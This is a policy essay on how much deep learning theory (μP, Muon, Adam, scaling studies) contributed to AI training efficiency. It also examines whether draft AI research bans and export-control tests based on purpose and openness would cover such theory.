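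Better data may matter more than any of these changes except the Transformer. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of seven recipes and seven text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0-fold gain and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. The oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, so the recipe figure excludes the gain from adopting the Transformer, which was the largest in Gundlach's study.

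Both studies also found that improvements overlap. Multiplying Patel and Han's two factors gives 44, but the combined gain they measured was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. In Gundlach's study, the gains measured separately multiply to 21.7, but the improvements together gave a gain of only 7.9. Multiplying the gains claimed in individual papers would therefore exaggerate progress, and this applies to theory papers too.

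### Where the innovations came from

The table lists the changes whose gains Gundlach and colleagues quantified. The first two gains are extrapolations to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the mixture-of-experts figure comes from other studies, and the rest were measured on the small Transformer.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | How it began |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | mostly trial and error |
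| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7 | measurement, with some calculus |
| Mixture-of-experts | up to 2 | mostly engineering |
| Normalising before each block instead of after it | 1.87 | trial and error, with theory afterwards |
| Adam instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 | both |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.44 | both |
| SwiGLU, a newer nonlinear function | 1.17 | trial and error |
| Learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 | trial and error |

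The Transformer's designers wanted a network that could process all the words of a sentence at once, and they tested variants on translation. They used a little theory when they chose to divide attention scores by √d.

Adam combined two earlier optimisers, AdaGrad and RMSProp. AdaGrad came from a proof about worst-case performance, while Geoffrey Hinton proposed RMSProp in a lecture as a practical trick. The 2014 paper on Adam included a proof that Adam converges. Other researchers later found an error in the proof, but by then Adam was widely used.

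Rotary encoding gives a Transformer the position of each token in the text. Its inventors required that position affect the attention score only through the distance between two tokens, then solved for an encoding that met this requirement. Noam Shazeer found the SwiGLU activation function by trying several alternatives, and attributed its success to "divine benevolence".

Counting every change except the Transformer as theory would put theory's share at 28%. Excluding rebalancing, which rests on measurement, lowers the share to at most 12%. The assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts probably makes up most of that, leaving a few per cent.

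However, this method can't detect theory's clearest contribution. Gundlach's group tuned the learning rate for each architecture, trying eight values at each of eleven widths. That makes the comparison fair, but it also removes any benefit from a rule that finds good learning rates with little compute. The largest gains claimed for μP and Muon are each about a factor of 2, though the doubts described earlier apply. At Ho's rate of progress, a factor of 2 takes about eight months.

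Compute-equivalent gains also don't measure the value of methods that make large runs possible. If a run diverges with the old method, no amount of extra compute will make that method match the new one. Patel and Han argue that making large runs possible was the main value of model research, since gradients explode or vanish and memory runs out as models grow. Theory about initial weights and update sizes addresses some of these failures.

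### Would fitting have found the same settings?

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Quick Paper Review* (2026) that deep learning theory has mostly explained results that experiments had already shown. He found the practical examples in the survey by Simon and colleagues weak for such a confident title. He accepted μP as an exception, but said that engineers could have derived such rules from experiments or simple toy models. Engineers he talked to said that academic theory had not helped them with large language models. The mathematician Daniel Murfet also thinks that AI capabilities have needed little theory.

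Chan is right that the derivation can be short, since the rule for Adam needs no theorem about infinite networks. He also asked whether other useful ideas needed heavy mathematics. His example was a set of toy models of how networks store more features than they have units. The mathematics of these models is much simpler than that of *Tensor Programs*, and the models led to tools that at least one leading AI company uses to inspect networks.

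One commenter suggested instead that if theory has become sophisticated and still explains little about the best language models, the important complexity may lie in the data, and theorists should study that. Patel and Han's results make this more plausible, at least for small models. Chan replied that a 2016 experiment had already shown that networks can fit random labels, so any account of why they generalise has to refer to the data or the task. He also doubted that a theory of data would be any more useful.

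Three days after the review, Chan partly changed his mind in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had thought of μP as the work of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but had since read earlier papers in which Google Brain researchers calculated how signals pass forwards and backwards through untrained networks. Yang had collaborated with one of these researchers, and their results include special cases of his master theorem. Chan, who was also influenced by discussions with Dmitry Vaintrob, concluded that at least one tradition in the field had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that held up in practice. A commenter on Chan's post *The paper that killed deep learning theory* argues that the tangent kernel keeps most of its faults even with corrections, while the mean-field limit is better behaved.

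Chan still thinks a theory of why networks generalise is far off. A reader objected that μP merely keeps the numbers inside a network at a stable size. Chan answered that μP is the main or only practical application of the theory. He took its existence as evidence against dismissing the field, but saw the lack of other applications as evidence for dismissing it.

The second post shows how theorists reached μP, but not that engineers needed the theory to get there. The best argument that they did is that an engineer can only sweep over settings somebody has thought of varying, and before μP most engineers tuned a single learning rate for the whole network. Searching for the right exponents without theory, with five values for the learning rate and five for the initial variance in each of three types of layer, would involve 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Each combination would need runs at several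 widths. Changing one exponent at a time would take only about 30 combinations, but the engineer would first have to suspect that different layers need different exponents, and interactions between exponents could hide the answer.

However, engineers may not need the exact rule. The fitted learning-rate formula from Shanghai, which used one rate for the whole network, did better than μTransfer. Gundlach's group also set their learning rates by fitting curves to small runs, as did Patel and Han for all but one of their recipes. Fitting can go badly wrong, as it did with the 2020 scaling law, but researchers corrected that law by measuring again.

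Engineers would probably have obtained most of μP's benefit by fitting, though later, and nobody has measured how much later. Muon is a harder case for Chan's first view, because fitting can set the numbers in a formula but can't produce a new formula. Somebody had to propose replacing the gradient with UVᵀ before anyone could test it. Theorists disagree about how often theory guides practice, and *The point of deep learning theory (and this blog)*, on the blog Under the Assumptions, promises examples both of theory that did so and of theory that mostly organised what practitioners already knew.

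### Evidence from other fields

Two American studies in the 1960s tried to trace useful inventions back to the research behind them. They reached opposite conclusions.

In Project Hindsight, the Department of Defense examined 20 weapon systems and identified about 700 research "events" that had made them possible, mostly from the previous 20 years. It classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3% were basic science without a practical aim.

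The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, then commissioned a study called TRACES. It traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the video recorder, back 50 years or more. About 70% of the key events were research without a practical aim, and much of that research was done 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

The different time spans explain much of the disagreement. A search going back 20 years from the 2022 release of μP's rule for Adam would find the tangent kernel and the work at Google Brain, but miss Radford Neal's 1994 result on infinitely wide networks. Project Hindsight would have treated such a result as background knowledge, whereas TRACES would have counted it. The choice of cases also mattered, because a weapon system combines many small engineering advances.

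Both studies produced results that suited the agencies funding them. They also began with successes and worked backwards, so neither could measure how much basic research produced nothing useful. Both counted events without establishing what would have happened if one had been missing, so they are poor evidence in the dispute about μP, which is about whether engineers would have achieved the same result another way.

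Ahmadpour and Jones (2017), in *The dual frontier*, used citations instead of expert judgement. They connected 4.8 million US patents with 32 million research papers and measured the distance between them in citation links. A paper that a patent cites directly is at distance 1, a paper cited by that paper is at distance 2, and so on. Of the papers that received any citations, 80% had a path to a later patent, and 61% of patents had a path back to a paper. The typical distance was 2 to 4. Computer science was among the fields closest to patents, and mathematics among the furthest.

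Deep learning theory sits between those two fields, and its most useful result had a short citation path to GPT-4. If OpenAI's report on the model, which cites *Tensor Programs V*, were a patent, Yang and Hu's theorem would be at a distance of at most 2. But the citation doesn't establish that OpenAI used μP, and citation counts miss methods that companies use without patenting or publishing them. Almost any paper also connects to some invention over enough links, so although the 80% figure shows that science and technology are closely connected, it doesn't show that 80% of papers were necessary for an invention.

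### What changes under a cap on compute

If the Transformer's gain grew with compute, the gains from future inventions might too. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, works out what this would mean for policy. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's study, it estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even at the slower rate, almost all of the improvement came from the Transformer.

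Forethought concludes that a cap on compute would last longer than older estimates implied, so restrictions on research would be less necessary. It also concludes that research restrictions would work less well if governments let compute grow, because improvements become easier to notice at larger scales. For example, even a clumsy Transformer with 2026 levels of compute would beat an LSTM by a wide margin. AI 2040, a plan that Forethought discusses, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms.

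Both conclusions depend on future improvements behaving like past ones. The evidence is mostly about pre-training, and Forethought found no clear measurements for reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress.

A compute cap would make methods that carry results from small runs to large ones more valuable, because tuning at full size would use up scarce compute. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a law limits a developer's whole project, including tuning, to 10²⁴ FLOP. This is stricter than MIRI's draft, which limits single runs. Suppose also that well-tuned settings have a compute-equivalent gain of 1.3 over a sensible guess, close to what Apple's researchers measured, and that tuning on small models uses 7% as much compute as the final run.

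| Approach | Final run | Equivalent run with guessed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the settings and train once | 1.00 × 10²⁴ | 1.00 × 10²⁴ |
| Four full-size trials, then a final run of the same size | 0.20 × 10²⁴ | 0.26 × 10²⁴ |
| Tune on small models, then train once | 0.93 × 10²⁴ | 1.21 × 10²⁴ |

Tuning at full size is worse than guessing the settings. Tuning on small models and transferring the settings to the full-size model works as well as guessing them and using 21% more compute than the legal limit. Without a cap, the developer could buy that extra compute, so transfer would only save money. Under the cap, the developer can't legally use more compute to get the same result. The advantage is still modest, worth about two months of progress at a factor of 3 a year, and a fitted formula could provide it as well as μP could.

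Ideas that need large tests would lose value. Scher notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly. An idea can also do poorly in small experiments and well in large ones. For example, a new architecture's gain might grow with compute as fast as the Transformer's did, but only break even with current designs at 10²² FLOP. With C FLOP of compute, its gain would be (C/10²²)^0.39, so at 10²⁴ FLOP it would cut the compute needed by a factor of six. In a test at 10²⁰ FLOP, it would need six times as much compute as current designs, and most researchers would abandon it.

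A theory that predicted how a new architecture's loss falls with compute could rescue such an idea, but theorists don't yet have one for language models. Researchers could instead compare the slopes of the two loss curves in small runs, but this is risky, as the wide range of results from Gundlach's own extrapolation shows.

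## Would the research bans drafted so far cover theory?

None of the three main draft treaties exempts deep learning theory or names it as a target. Under MIRI's agreement of November 2025, a proof that only explains an existing method would probably stay legal. Whether a method like μTransfer would be legal would depend on how officials interpreted the agreement's word "dramatically". An earlier draft, published with a popular book, would restrict research that improves efficiency at all. A third, from 2023, defines efficiency gains but does not restrict the research that produces them.

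### What the research clauses cover

Article VIII of the agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts only research that "would materially advance toward ASI" or make compliance harder to verify. Article II defines ASI, or artificial superintelligence, as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In Article VIII's list of examples, the entry closest to theory covers improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI systems, if they would either "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to develop such systems. Other entries cover decentralised training, methods designed to evade the compute thresholds, and better chips. The list is open-ended, so research that meets the general test is restricted even if it isn't listed.

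The agreement sets no threshold for "dramatically". Scher and colleagues hint at one when they argue for the ban, describing a threefold fall in required compute each year as steady progress and using the Transformer, at 7.2×, as their example of a sudden jump. If only jumps of that size count, the clause would not cover μP, Muon or the Chinchilla study, whose largest claimed gains are about 2×. But it would also miss most of the research that weakens a cap on compute. Four improvements of 1.3×, each about as large as the one Apple's researchers measured, multiply to 2.9×, almost a full year of the progress the ban is supposed to stop.

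In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues read it much more broadly. They write that the prohibition would need to cover all research that "might make AIs more efficient to train". "Might" is a far weaker condition than "would", and the size requirement is gone. A large part of deep learning theory meets this test, including work whose authors only hope for practical benefits. The notes are commentary, not treaty text, but officials would probably consult them when the article is unclear.

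The broader reading is close to the earlier treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The treaty's own *Article VIII* covers improvements to "the methods used to create frontier models" that would increase either capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". It sets no minimum size for an improvement, so a saving of 1% would count. The definition of these methods includes architectures, optimisers, data curation and "other training methods", and leaves out only techniques such as prompting, which don't change a trained model's weights. The treaty also restricts all research into AI paradigms other than machine learning, while MIRI's later agreement covers such research only where it would materially advance towards superintelligence.

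*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines an "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in AI methods that leads to better capabilities or reduces the computation, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI. Much applied theory would fit this definition, but no later article in the draft uses the term. Countries would instead prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulate those between 10²¹ and 10²⁴, and meet every year to revise the thresholds as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 in the first year and governments lowered the upper threshold to match, the new threshold would be 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer could legally train Chinchilla, which took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, in the first year but not in the second. Theorists could keep publishing, but their advances would lower the limit developers face. The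 draft also allows stricter national rules, so countries could add their own research bans.

These texts are illustrations, and their drafters expect governments to negotiate the details. The drafters of the book's treaty also write that they are not well versed in international law. A word such as "dramatically" may therefore not appear in a real treaty, but negotiators would still have to settle the same questions.

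### The bills of September 2026

Legislators have since proposed national bans that focus on AI systems. In the United Kingdom, Alex Sobel MP introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, Miotti's non-profit, drafted it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligent systems and also monitor and restrict "precursors", which are resources or inputs that could contribute to developing them. The bill could cover theory if published methods count as inputs, but not if the term is limited to things like chips and data.

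In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues for prohibiting superintelligence while other AI development continues. His proposal is narrower than either of the treaties that restrict research, and it is consistent with his 2023 draft, which also did not restrict researchers.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed in the United States by Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who violate either measure could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both measures are aimed at AI systems, according to the sponsors' summary, but a company's theorists might reasonably ask whether their work counts as part of development.

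### Why the exception for applications doesn't help

MIRI's agreement permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. Theory would rarely qualify for this exception, because theorists look for results that hold across many tasks. For example, the exception could cover a hospital team that tuned a tumour detector by trial and error, but not a theorist who proved why the same tuning works for every wide network. The book's treaty has no such exception for research.

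Work outside the exception is still legal unless it meets the general test. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, Article VIII explicitly permits research that lacks the restricted properties. The article itself is less direct, stating that it restricts "only" certain research. Unlike an applied researcher, a theorist could not point to a named category, so she would have to argue about what her results might lead to.

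Neither version of Article VIII makes an exception for safety research. This is surprising, because Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has succeeded for years. The book's treaty would let governments fund research on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Under both plans, safety work could get special permission only for training runs.

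The legal test in Article VIII also omits the researcher's purpose. It depends on what the research would do, although Scher and colleagues, in defending the ban, describe its target as research "aimed at this goal", meaning superintelligence.

### Controlled or prohibited

An international body called the Research Controls division would sort all restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled research, but their governments would monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Prohibited research would have to stop. The book's treaty has the same two classes but uses the word "banned" instead of "prohibited". Neither text has a test for telling the classes apart, so the division would have to develop one.

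The difference matters a great deal to universities. Governments would have to stop anyone in their territory from doing prohibited research. They also could not assist or share it, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues made this list long so that people could not escape responsibility by splitting a project between countries. These duties fall on governments, which would need national laws to apply them to a private university or a journal.

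If the division put μTransfer in the prohibited class, a state university could no longer teach it in an optimisation course, even though the full paper and the software have been public since 2022. Article VIII has no exception for work published before the agreement. The ban on teaching would not apply if μTransfer were in the controlled class.

Article IX makes the status of controlled research less clear. It requires each country to penalise "restricted research", which in Article VIII includes both classes. Taken literally, this means a researcher could be penalised for controlled work that the agreement allows. This is probably a drafting mistake, since there is little reason to monitor research that is penalised anyway, but the book's treaty contains it too.

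Researchers could ask the division for a ruling, but that ruling might change later. If waiting would create a security risk, the official in charge of the technical body could immediately redraw the boundaries of restricted research, which could make a theorist's project illegal. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. In MIRI's agreement, this council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto. In the book's treaty, it has 15 members and decides by majority.

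Scher leaves the scope of such bans open, but suggests that organisations and researchers working close to the boundary could register their plans in advance, mainly to prevent accidental violations. However, Scher notes that predicting the downstream effects of research is "inherently difficult". The division would have to make such predictions, because the test in Article VIII is what the research "would" do.

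### Five test cases

Five pieces of work can show where the drafts draw the line:

- *Tensor Programs IV* (2020), in which Yang and Hu proved their theorem about infinite-width limits and proposed μP.
- *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which turned μP into μTransfer, a method for tuning large models cheaply.
- Hayou's proof of learning-rate transfer, which came after engineers were already using the method and didn't change it.
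- The Chinchilla study (2022), which used measurements to find a better balance between model size and training text.
- Singular learning theory, when researchers pursue it for safety.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with models in which many different weights produce the same behaviour. For example, a tiny network with the output a·b·x behaves identically for every pair of weights a and b with the same product. With n training examples, the theory ranks solutions approximately by

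nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss and λ is smaller when the weights have more freedom to vary without changing the loss much. Lower values are better, so between two solutions with the same loss, an idealised form of training favours the one with more freedom. Some researchers, including Daniel Murfet, hope to use λ to detect when a network develops new internal structure during training, which could help people notice dangerous abilities early.

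The table applies the wording of each draft to the five cases. For MIRI's agreement it uses Article VIII itself, without the broader notes.

| Work | Scher and colleagues, 2025 | If Anyone Builds It | Miotti, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tensor Programs IV* | Probably outside: no saving large enough for "dramatically reduce" | Probably restricted: μP is a "training method", but its effect on efficiency was uncertain | Fits the definition in hindsight ("lead to"); research stays legal |
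| *Tensor Programs V* | Unclear: "dramatically" depends on the comparison | Restricted: "efficiency of AI development" | Fits the definition ("cost"); research stays legal |
| Hayou's proof | Outside: no "improvement" to a method | Probably outside, unless publishing it "shares" banned research | Doesn't fit the definition; research stays legal |
| Chinchilla study | Unclear: is a twofold gain "dramatic"? | Restricted: "efficiency of AI development" | Fits the definition ("computational resources"); research stays legal, but governments regulate the larger runs |
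| Singular learning theory for safety | Outside, unless results "would materially advance" AI | Outside, unless results improve a training method | Fits the definition only if it leads to an improvement; research stays legal |

*Tensor Programs V* is hard to classify under MIRI's agreement because the amount of compute its method, μTransfer, saves depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. It saves most of the compute needed to tune the GPT-3 model at full size, but none if the developer would otherwise have guessed the settings and trained once, and a lawyer for the researchers would choose the second comparison. The improvement in the finished model might still count, but its size is uncertain.

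The Chinchilla study has a clearer effect on compute, since a better balance between model size and training text could have matched Gopher's performance with about half as much. It is less clear whether choosing a smaller model and more text is a new "method". The definition in the book's treaty is broad enough to avoid this problem. Under MIRI's agreement, an official could argue that the study only measured how existing methods behave, but the argument would be weak because developers can use the result to train the same kind of model better.

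Hayou's proof could be restricted indirectly. It describes μP and gives engineers another reason to trust μP, so if the division prohibited μTransfer, publishing the proof might count as sharing or encouraging prohibited research. The same would apply to textbooks and surveys that explain μTransfer without improving it.

Under either version of Article VIII, the safety purpose of singular learning theory makes no difference to whether the work is restricted. If λ also turned out to help engineers choose training data, the same paper could become restricted. The division could let the safety work continue under monitoring by putting the paper in the controlled class, but the text doesn't require it to.

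The compute rules in MIRI's agreement also limit training runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list. Article II counts a large hyperparameter search as a training run. The whole μTransfer search for the GPT-3 model was below the limit, but the final run was just above it, so μTransfer would have had to be on the list. The agreement could therefore keep a new method out of large monitored runs, though not smaller ones, even where the research behind it was legal.

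### A theorem before its use

Yang and Hu published their theorem in November 2020. Within about a year, they and their colleagues had turned it into a method for tuning large language models. If MIRI's agreement had been in force, would the theorem have counted as restricted research when they wrote it?

One answer is that a law should judge research by what it led to. The theorem was then restricted from the start, though Yang and Hu had no way of knowing. Miotti's definition works this way, since it counts an advance that "leads to" a saving. This is harmless in his draft, which attaches no penalty to such an advance. But if a law did carry penalties, researchers could break it through work whose consequences appeared only later.

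The word "would" in Article VIII fits a forecast better. Officials would ask what a competent person could have expected from the paper in November 2020. The paper's small test of learning rates would have given them some evidence, but the proofs did not cover Adam, and nobody had yet shown that the best settings transferred to a large language model. A cautious official might have classed the work as controlled. Prohibiting it would have been hard to justify from the wording of the article, but easier from the notes, which use "might".

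The division could also leave the theorem unrestricted and act once its use became clear. The agreement allows the division to change its definitions in response to new information, and Article IX requires countries to set up secure systems for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries". Yang and his colleagues could have reported the rule for Adam instead of publishing it. But by then the theorem would have been public for months, and another reader could have worked out the short derivation. The division could have reliably contained the rule only by restricting the theorem before anyone knew it was useful.

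## Can a rule go by the researcher's purpose, openness or stage of work?

Officials often can't predict what a theorem will lead to, but they can ask why the researcher did the work, whether she means to publish it, and how close it is to practical use. Export-control law, which limits the goods and know-how that can be sent abroad, already uses all three tests to decide which research to exempt. Negotiators could copy its wording into an agreement on AI. The tests give different results for most of the five test cases, but *Tensor Programs IV*, the 2020 paper whose theorem led to μTransfer, would probably pass all three.

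The table shows which cases each test would exempt. The last column uses technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in use).

| Work | Purpose: no specific practical aim | Openness: intended for publication | Stage: readiness level 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tensor Programs IV* | Probably exempt | Exempt | Probably exempt, though its small experiments could put it at 3 |
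| *Tensor Programs V* | Not exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Hayou's proof | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if officials rate the proof, but not if they rate the method it explains |
| Chinchilla study | Not exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Singular learning theory for safety | Probably not exempt: detecting dangerous abilities is a practical aim | Exempt if published | Exempt as mathematics, but not once the tools work |

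### Purpose

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022), which about forty governments use to coordinate their export controls, exempts "basic scientific research" from its controls on technology. Technology here means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. The European Union's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) has the same exemption, even for nuclear technology. EU Regulation 2021/821 defines basic scientific research as experimental or theoretical work done "principally to acquire new knowledge of the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts" and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

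The words "principally" and "primarily" allow for mixed motives, so somebody has to decide which motive is the main one. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), a non-binding guide for research organisations, leaves the first decision to the exporter. The European Commission considers the researcher the best person to classify her own work, with help from the university's compliance staff and, in cases of doubt, the national authority. It also cautions that a project that scientists call basic research may not meet the legal definition.

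The exemption for basic research matters less often in export control than one might expect, because outside the nuclear category the EU controls information only if it is "peculiarly responsible" for an item's listed performance. One entry covers chips that convert analogue signals to digital ones at a resolution of at least 16 bits and a rate of more than 65 million samples a second. A manual for making slower 16-bit chips falls outside the controls, so nobody needs to ask whether it is basic research. MIRI's Article VIII has no such specifications for training methods, so a purpose exemption there would have to settle many more cases.

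The best-known dispute over the definition concerned bird flu. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had modified the H5N1 virus to spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government required him to get an export licence before publishing. According to the CIDRAP News article *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, he described the study both as basic research and as useful for surveillance, vaccines and drugs. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. He could have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without it.

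His employer sued and lost. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reports that the court ruled that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research. The court also said that exceptions should be read strictly and that scientists have no right to decide whether their own work is basic. In 2015 an appeal court annulled the ruling because Erasmus already had its licence, which left no case to hear. *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, a 2015 interview on the blog Arms Control Law, points out that the appeal court never decided whether the research was basic.

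The first court's reasoning could count against a theorist whose aim really is to understand. Fouchier said he wanted to understand how the virus spreads among mammals, and he studied this by making it airborne. Similarly, Yang and Hu wanted to know whether an infinitely wide network can learn features, and they showed that it can by constructing a scheme, μP, in which it does. A strict court could call that construction a practical goal too, although the paper's main result is a theorem that classifies all such schemes.

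### Understanding and use together

The *Frascati Manual*, the OECD's standard guide to research statistics, has finer categories. It defines basic research as work with no particular use in view and divides it into two kinds. Researchers do pure basic research only to advance knowledge, without trying to apply the results. Oriented basic research, in the European Commission's summary, is expected to produce a broad base of knowledge for solving present or future problems. OECD's *Frascati Manual 2002* (2002) counts companies' fuel-cell research as oriented basic research when they do it to prepare for the next generation of technology.

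Much of the deep learning theory done in company laboratories is probably oriented basic research. If an agreement exempted all basic research, a company could study how very large networks train, with its next generation of models in mind, and remain exempt. If the agreement exempted only pure basic research, the exemption would exclude many university theorists too. Simon and colleagues, for example, say they hope their theory will improve both training and oversight.

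The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) also presents its definitions as tools for measurement, which is a different purpose from enforcing a ban. If a university reports some applied research as basic, a national statistic is slightly wrong, but under a research ban somebody could go to prison for the same mistake.

Donald Stokes, an American political scientist, objected to placing research on a line from basic to applied. In his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*, he asked separately whether a researcher seeks fundamental understanding and whether she has a use in mind. Niels Bohr, who worked out a model of the atom, sought only understanding. Thomas Edison wanted working products and cared little about the underlying science. Louis Pasteur wanted both to understand microbes and to prevent food spoilage and disease. Stokes called work like Pasteur's "use-inspired basic research".

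If Stokes is right, a rule that uses the word "primarily" requires many researchers to rank two aims that they pursue together. Koos van der Bruggen, who helped to develop the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, told Arms Control Law that he sometimes wonders whether fundamental research still exists in the life sciences, because researchers think about applications from the start. In deep learning theory, *Tensor Programs V* combines the two aims by explaining why the best learning rate changes with width and showing how to tune a large model with little compute.

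The definition treats good and bad practical aims alike. Watanabe's original mathematics would be exempt as a study of fundamental principles. A researcher who uses the same mathematics to detect dangerous abilities would probably lose the exemption, because she has a specific practical aim. This is the wrong result for an agreement meant to reduce the danger from AI.

A laboratory could also describe engineering work as theory. "Which learning rate should we use for our next model?" is a practical question, while "How does the best learning rate depend on width?" sounds like a scientific one, but the laboratory could answer both with the same training runs. DeepMind's researchers could have presented the Chinchilla study as research on how loss depends on model size and data, without mentioning a compute budget. To determine the purpose of such work, officials would need to check internal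 messages, budgets and who received the results first, not just the paper.

Still, a purpose test, unlike one based on forecast consequences, lets a researcher obey the law without predicting the future, because she knows her own aims when she begins. If officials judge her by her aims at that time, a later discovery by somebody else can't make her guilty. The test would also direct enforcement at teams trying to build more capable systems.

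Several changes would make a rule based on purpose harder to abuse. Researchers could register a short statement of their aims before they have results. Officials could consider the employer's and funder's aims as well as the author's. The agreement could list safety as a permitted purpose, and an independent commission could settle doubtful cases. After the Fouchier affair, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences recommended a permanent commission to advise scientists, but the government declined in October 2014 because it thought its own offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that those offices are part of the government and therefore not independent. None of these changes would deal with a theorist who honestly seeks understanding and finds a way to save compute.

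### Openness

American policy mostly doesn't depend on the researcher's aims. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), a directive known as NSDD-189, covers federally funded research at universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary or industrial work, whose results companies and governments ordinarily keep to themselves. The results of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, and it must consider whether to do so before awarding the grant.

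The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, applies a similar rule to privately funded work. Section 734.8 of its regulations exempts technology and software that arise during or result from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish them. The definition of fundamental research covers mathematics as well as science and engineering, but excludes work for which the researchers have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may review a paper before publication to protect a patent or remove its own confidential information, but the results can become subject to the controls once somebody decides to keep them proprietary.

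The research organisation applies this test itself, and most of the evidence is in its contracts. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental research exclusion exemption*, guidance for staff at a US national laboratory, bases the test on whether the work is fundamental research, whether the researchers intend to publish, and whether they have accepted any limits on publication or on who may take part. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies whether or not a journal accepts it.

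In Europe, planning to publish technology doesn't exempt it from control. The EU exempts technology already "in the public domain", and the European Commission stresses that releasing controlled technology could break the law. A researcher in the United States could therefore publish a preprint containing a controlled production method without a licence, while a European researcher would need one unless her work counted as basic scientific research.

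The American rule makes sense for its original purpose in 1985, which was to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. A National Academy of Sciences study had found that much technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that little of it came through universities and open publication. The directive also treats the free exchange of ideas as a source of American strength. Under such a policy, hiding research from one foreigner makes little sense if everybody else can read it. BIS applies the same logic to its Entity List of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. An American university may work with a listed organisation without a licence if the collaboration stays within fundamental research.

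The *Physics Today* article *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as "a milestone". Another article from the period, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, found a loophole in the directive and its covering memorandum. The directive allows restrictions on unclassified research where "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide for them, so Congress could pass a ban on AI research without contradicting it.

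An openness test suits such a ban poorly, however, because publication spreads the methods that the ban is meant to contain. Suppose a company discovers a method that halves the compute needed to train a given model. Only that company benefits if it keeps the method secret, but if it publishes, anyone can use a training run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval under MIRI's draft, to do what used to take 2 × 10²² FLOP. Yet the American test would restrict the method only if the company kept it secret.

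*Tensor Programs V* came with a public software package, so a test of openness would exempt it as fully as Hayou's proof. A laboratory could get its engineering exempted by publishing it, without having to disguise it as theory. A theorist, though, would lose her exemption if her employer held back a harmless proof for commercial reasons.

Exempting only secret research instead would not solve the problem, because the largest developers could go on improving their methods in private. It would hurt universities most, since academics depend on publishing, and it would make it harder for outsiders to check anyone's claims.

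Openness helps enforcement. Inspectors can read open research, and a contract is better evidence than a researcher's account of her motives. An openness test also protects theorists from surprises, because a paper written for publication stays exempt even if somebody later finds a use for it. And countries that don't trust one another have reason to fear secret programmes more than open ones.

An agreement could keep these benefits by requiring researchers to register their projects, show the results to a reviewer and publish once the reviewer had cleared them. The American regulation similarly treats government-funded work subject to prepublication review as fundamental research once the researchers have met the government's conditions and are free to publish. Under a ban, though, the reviewer would have to base any refusal on the content or likely effect of the work.

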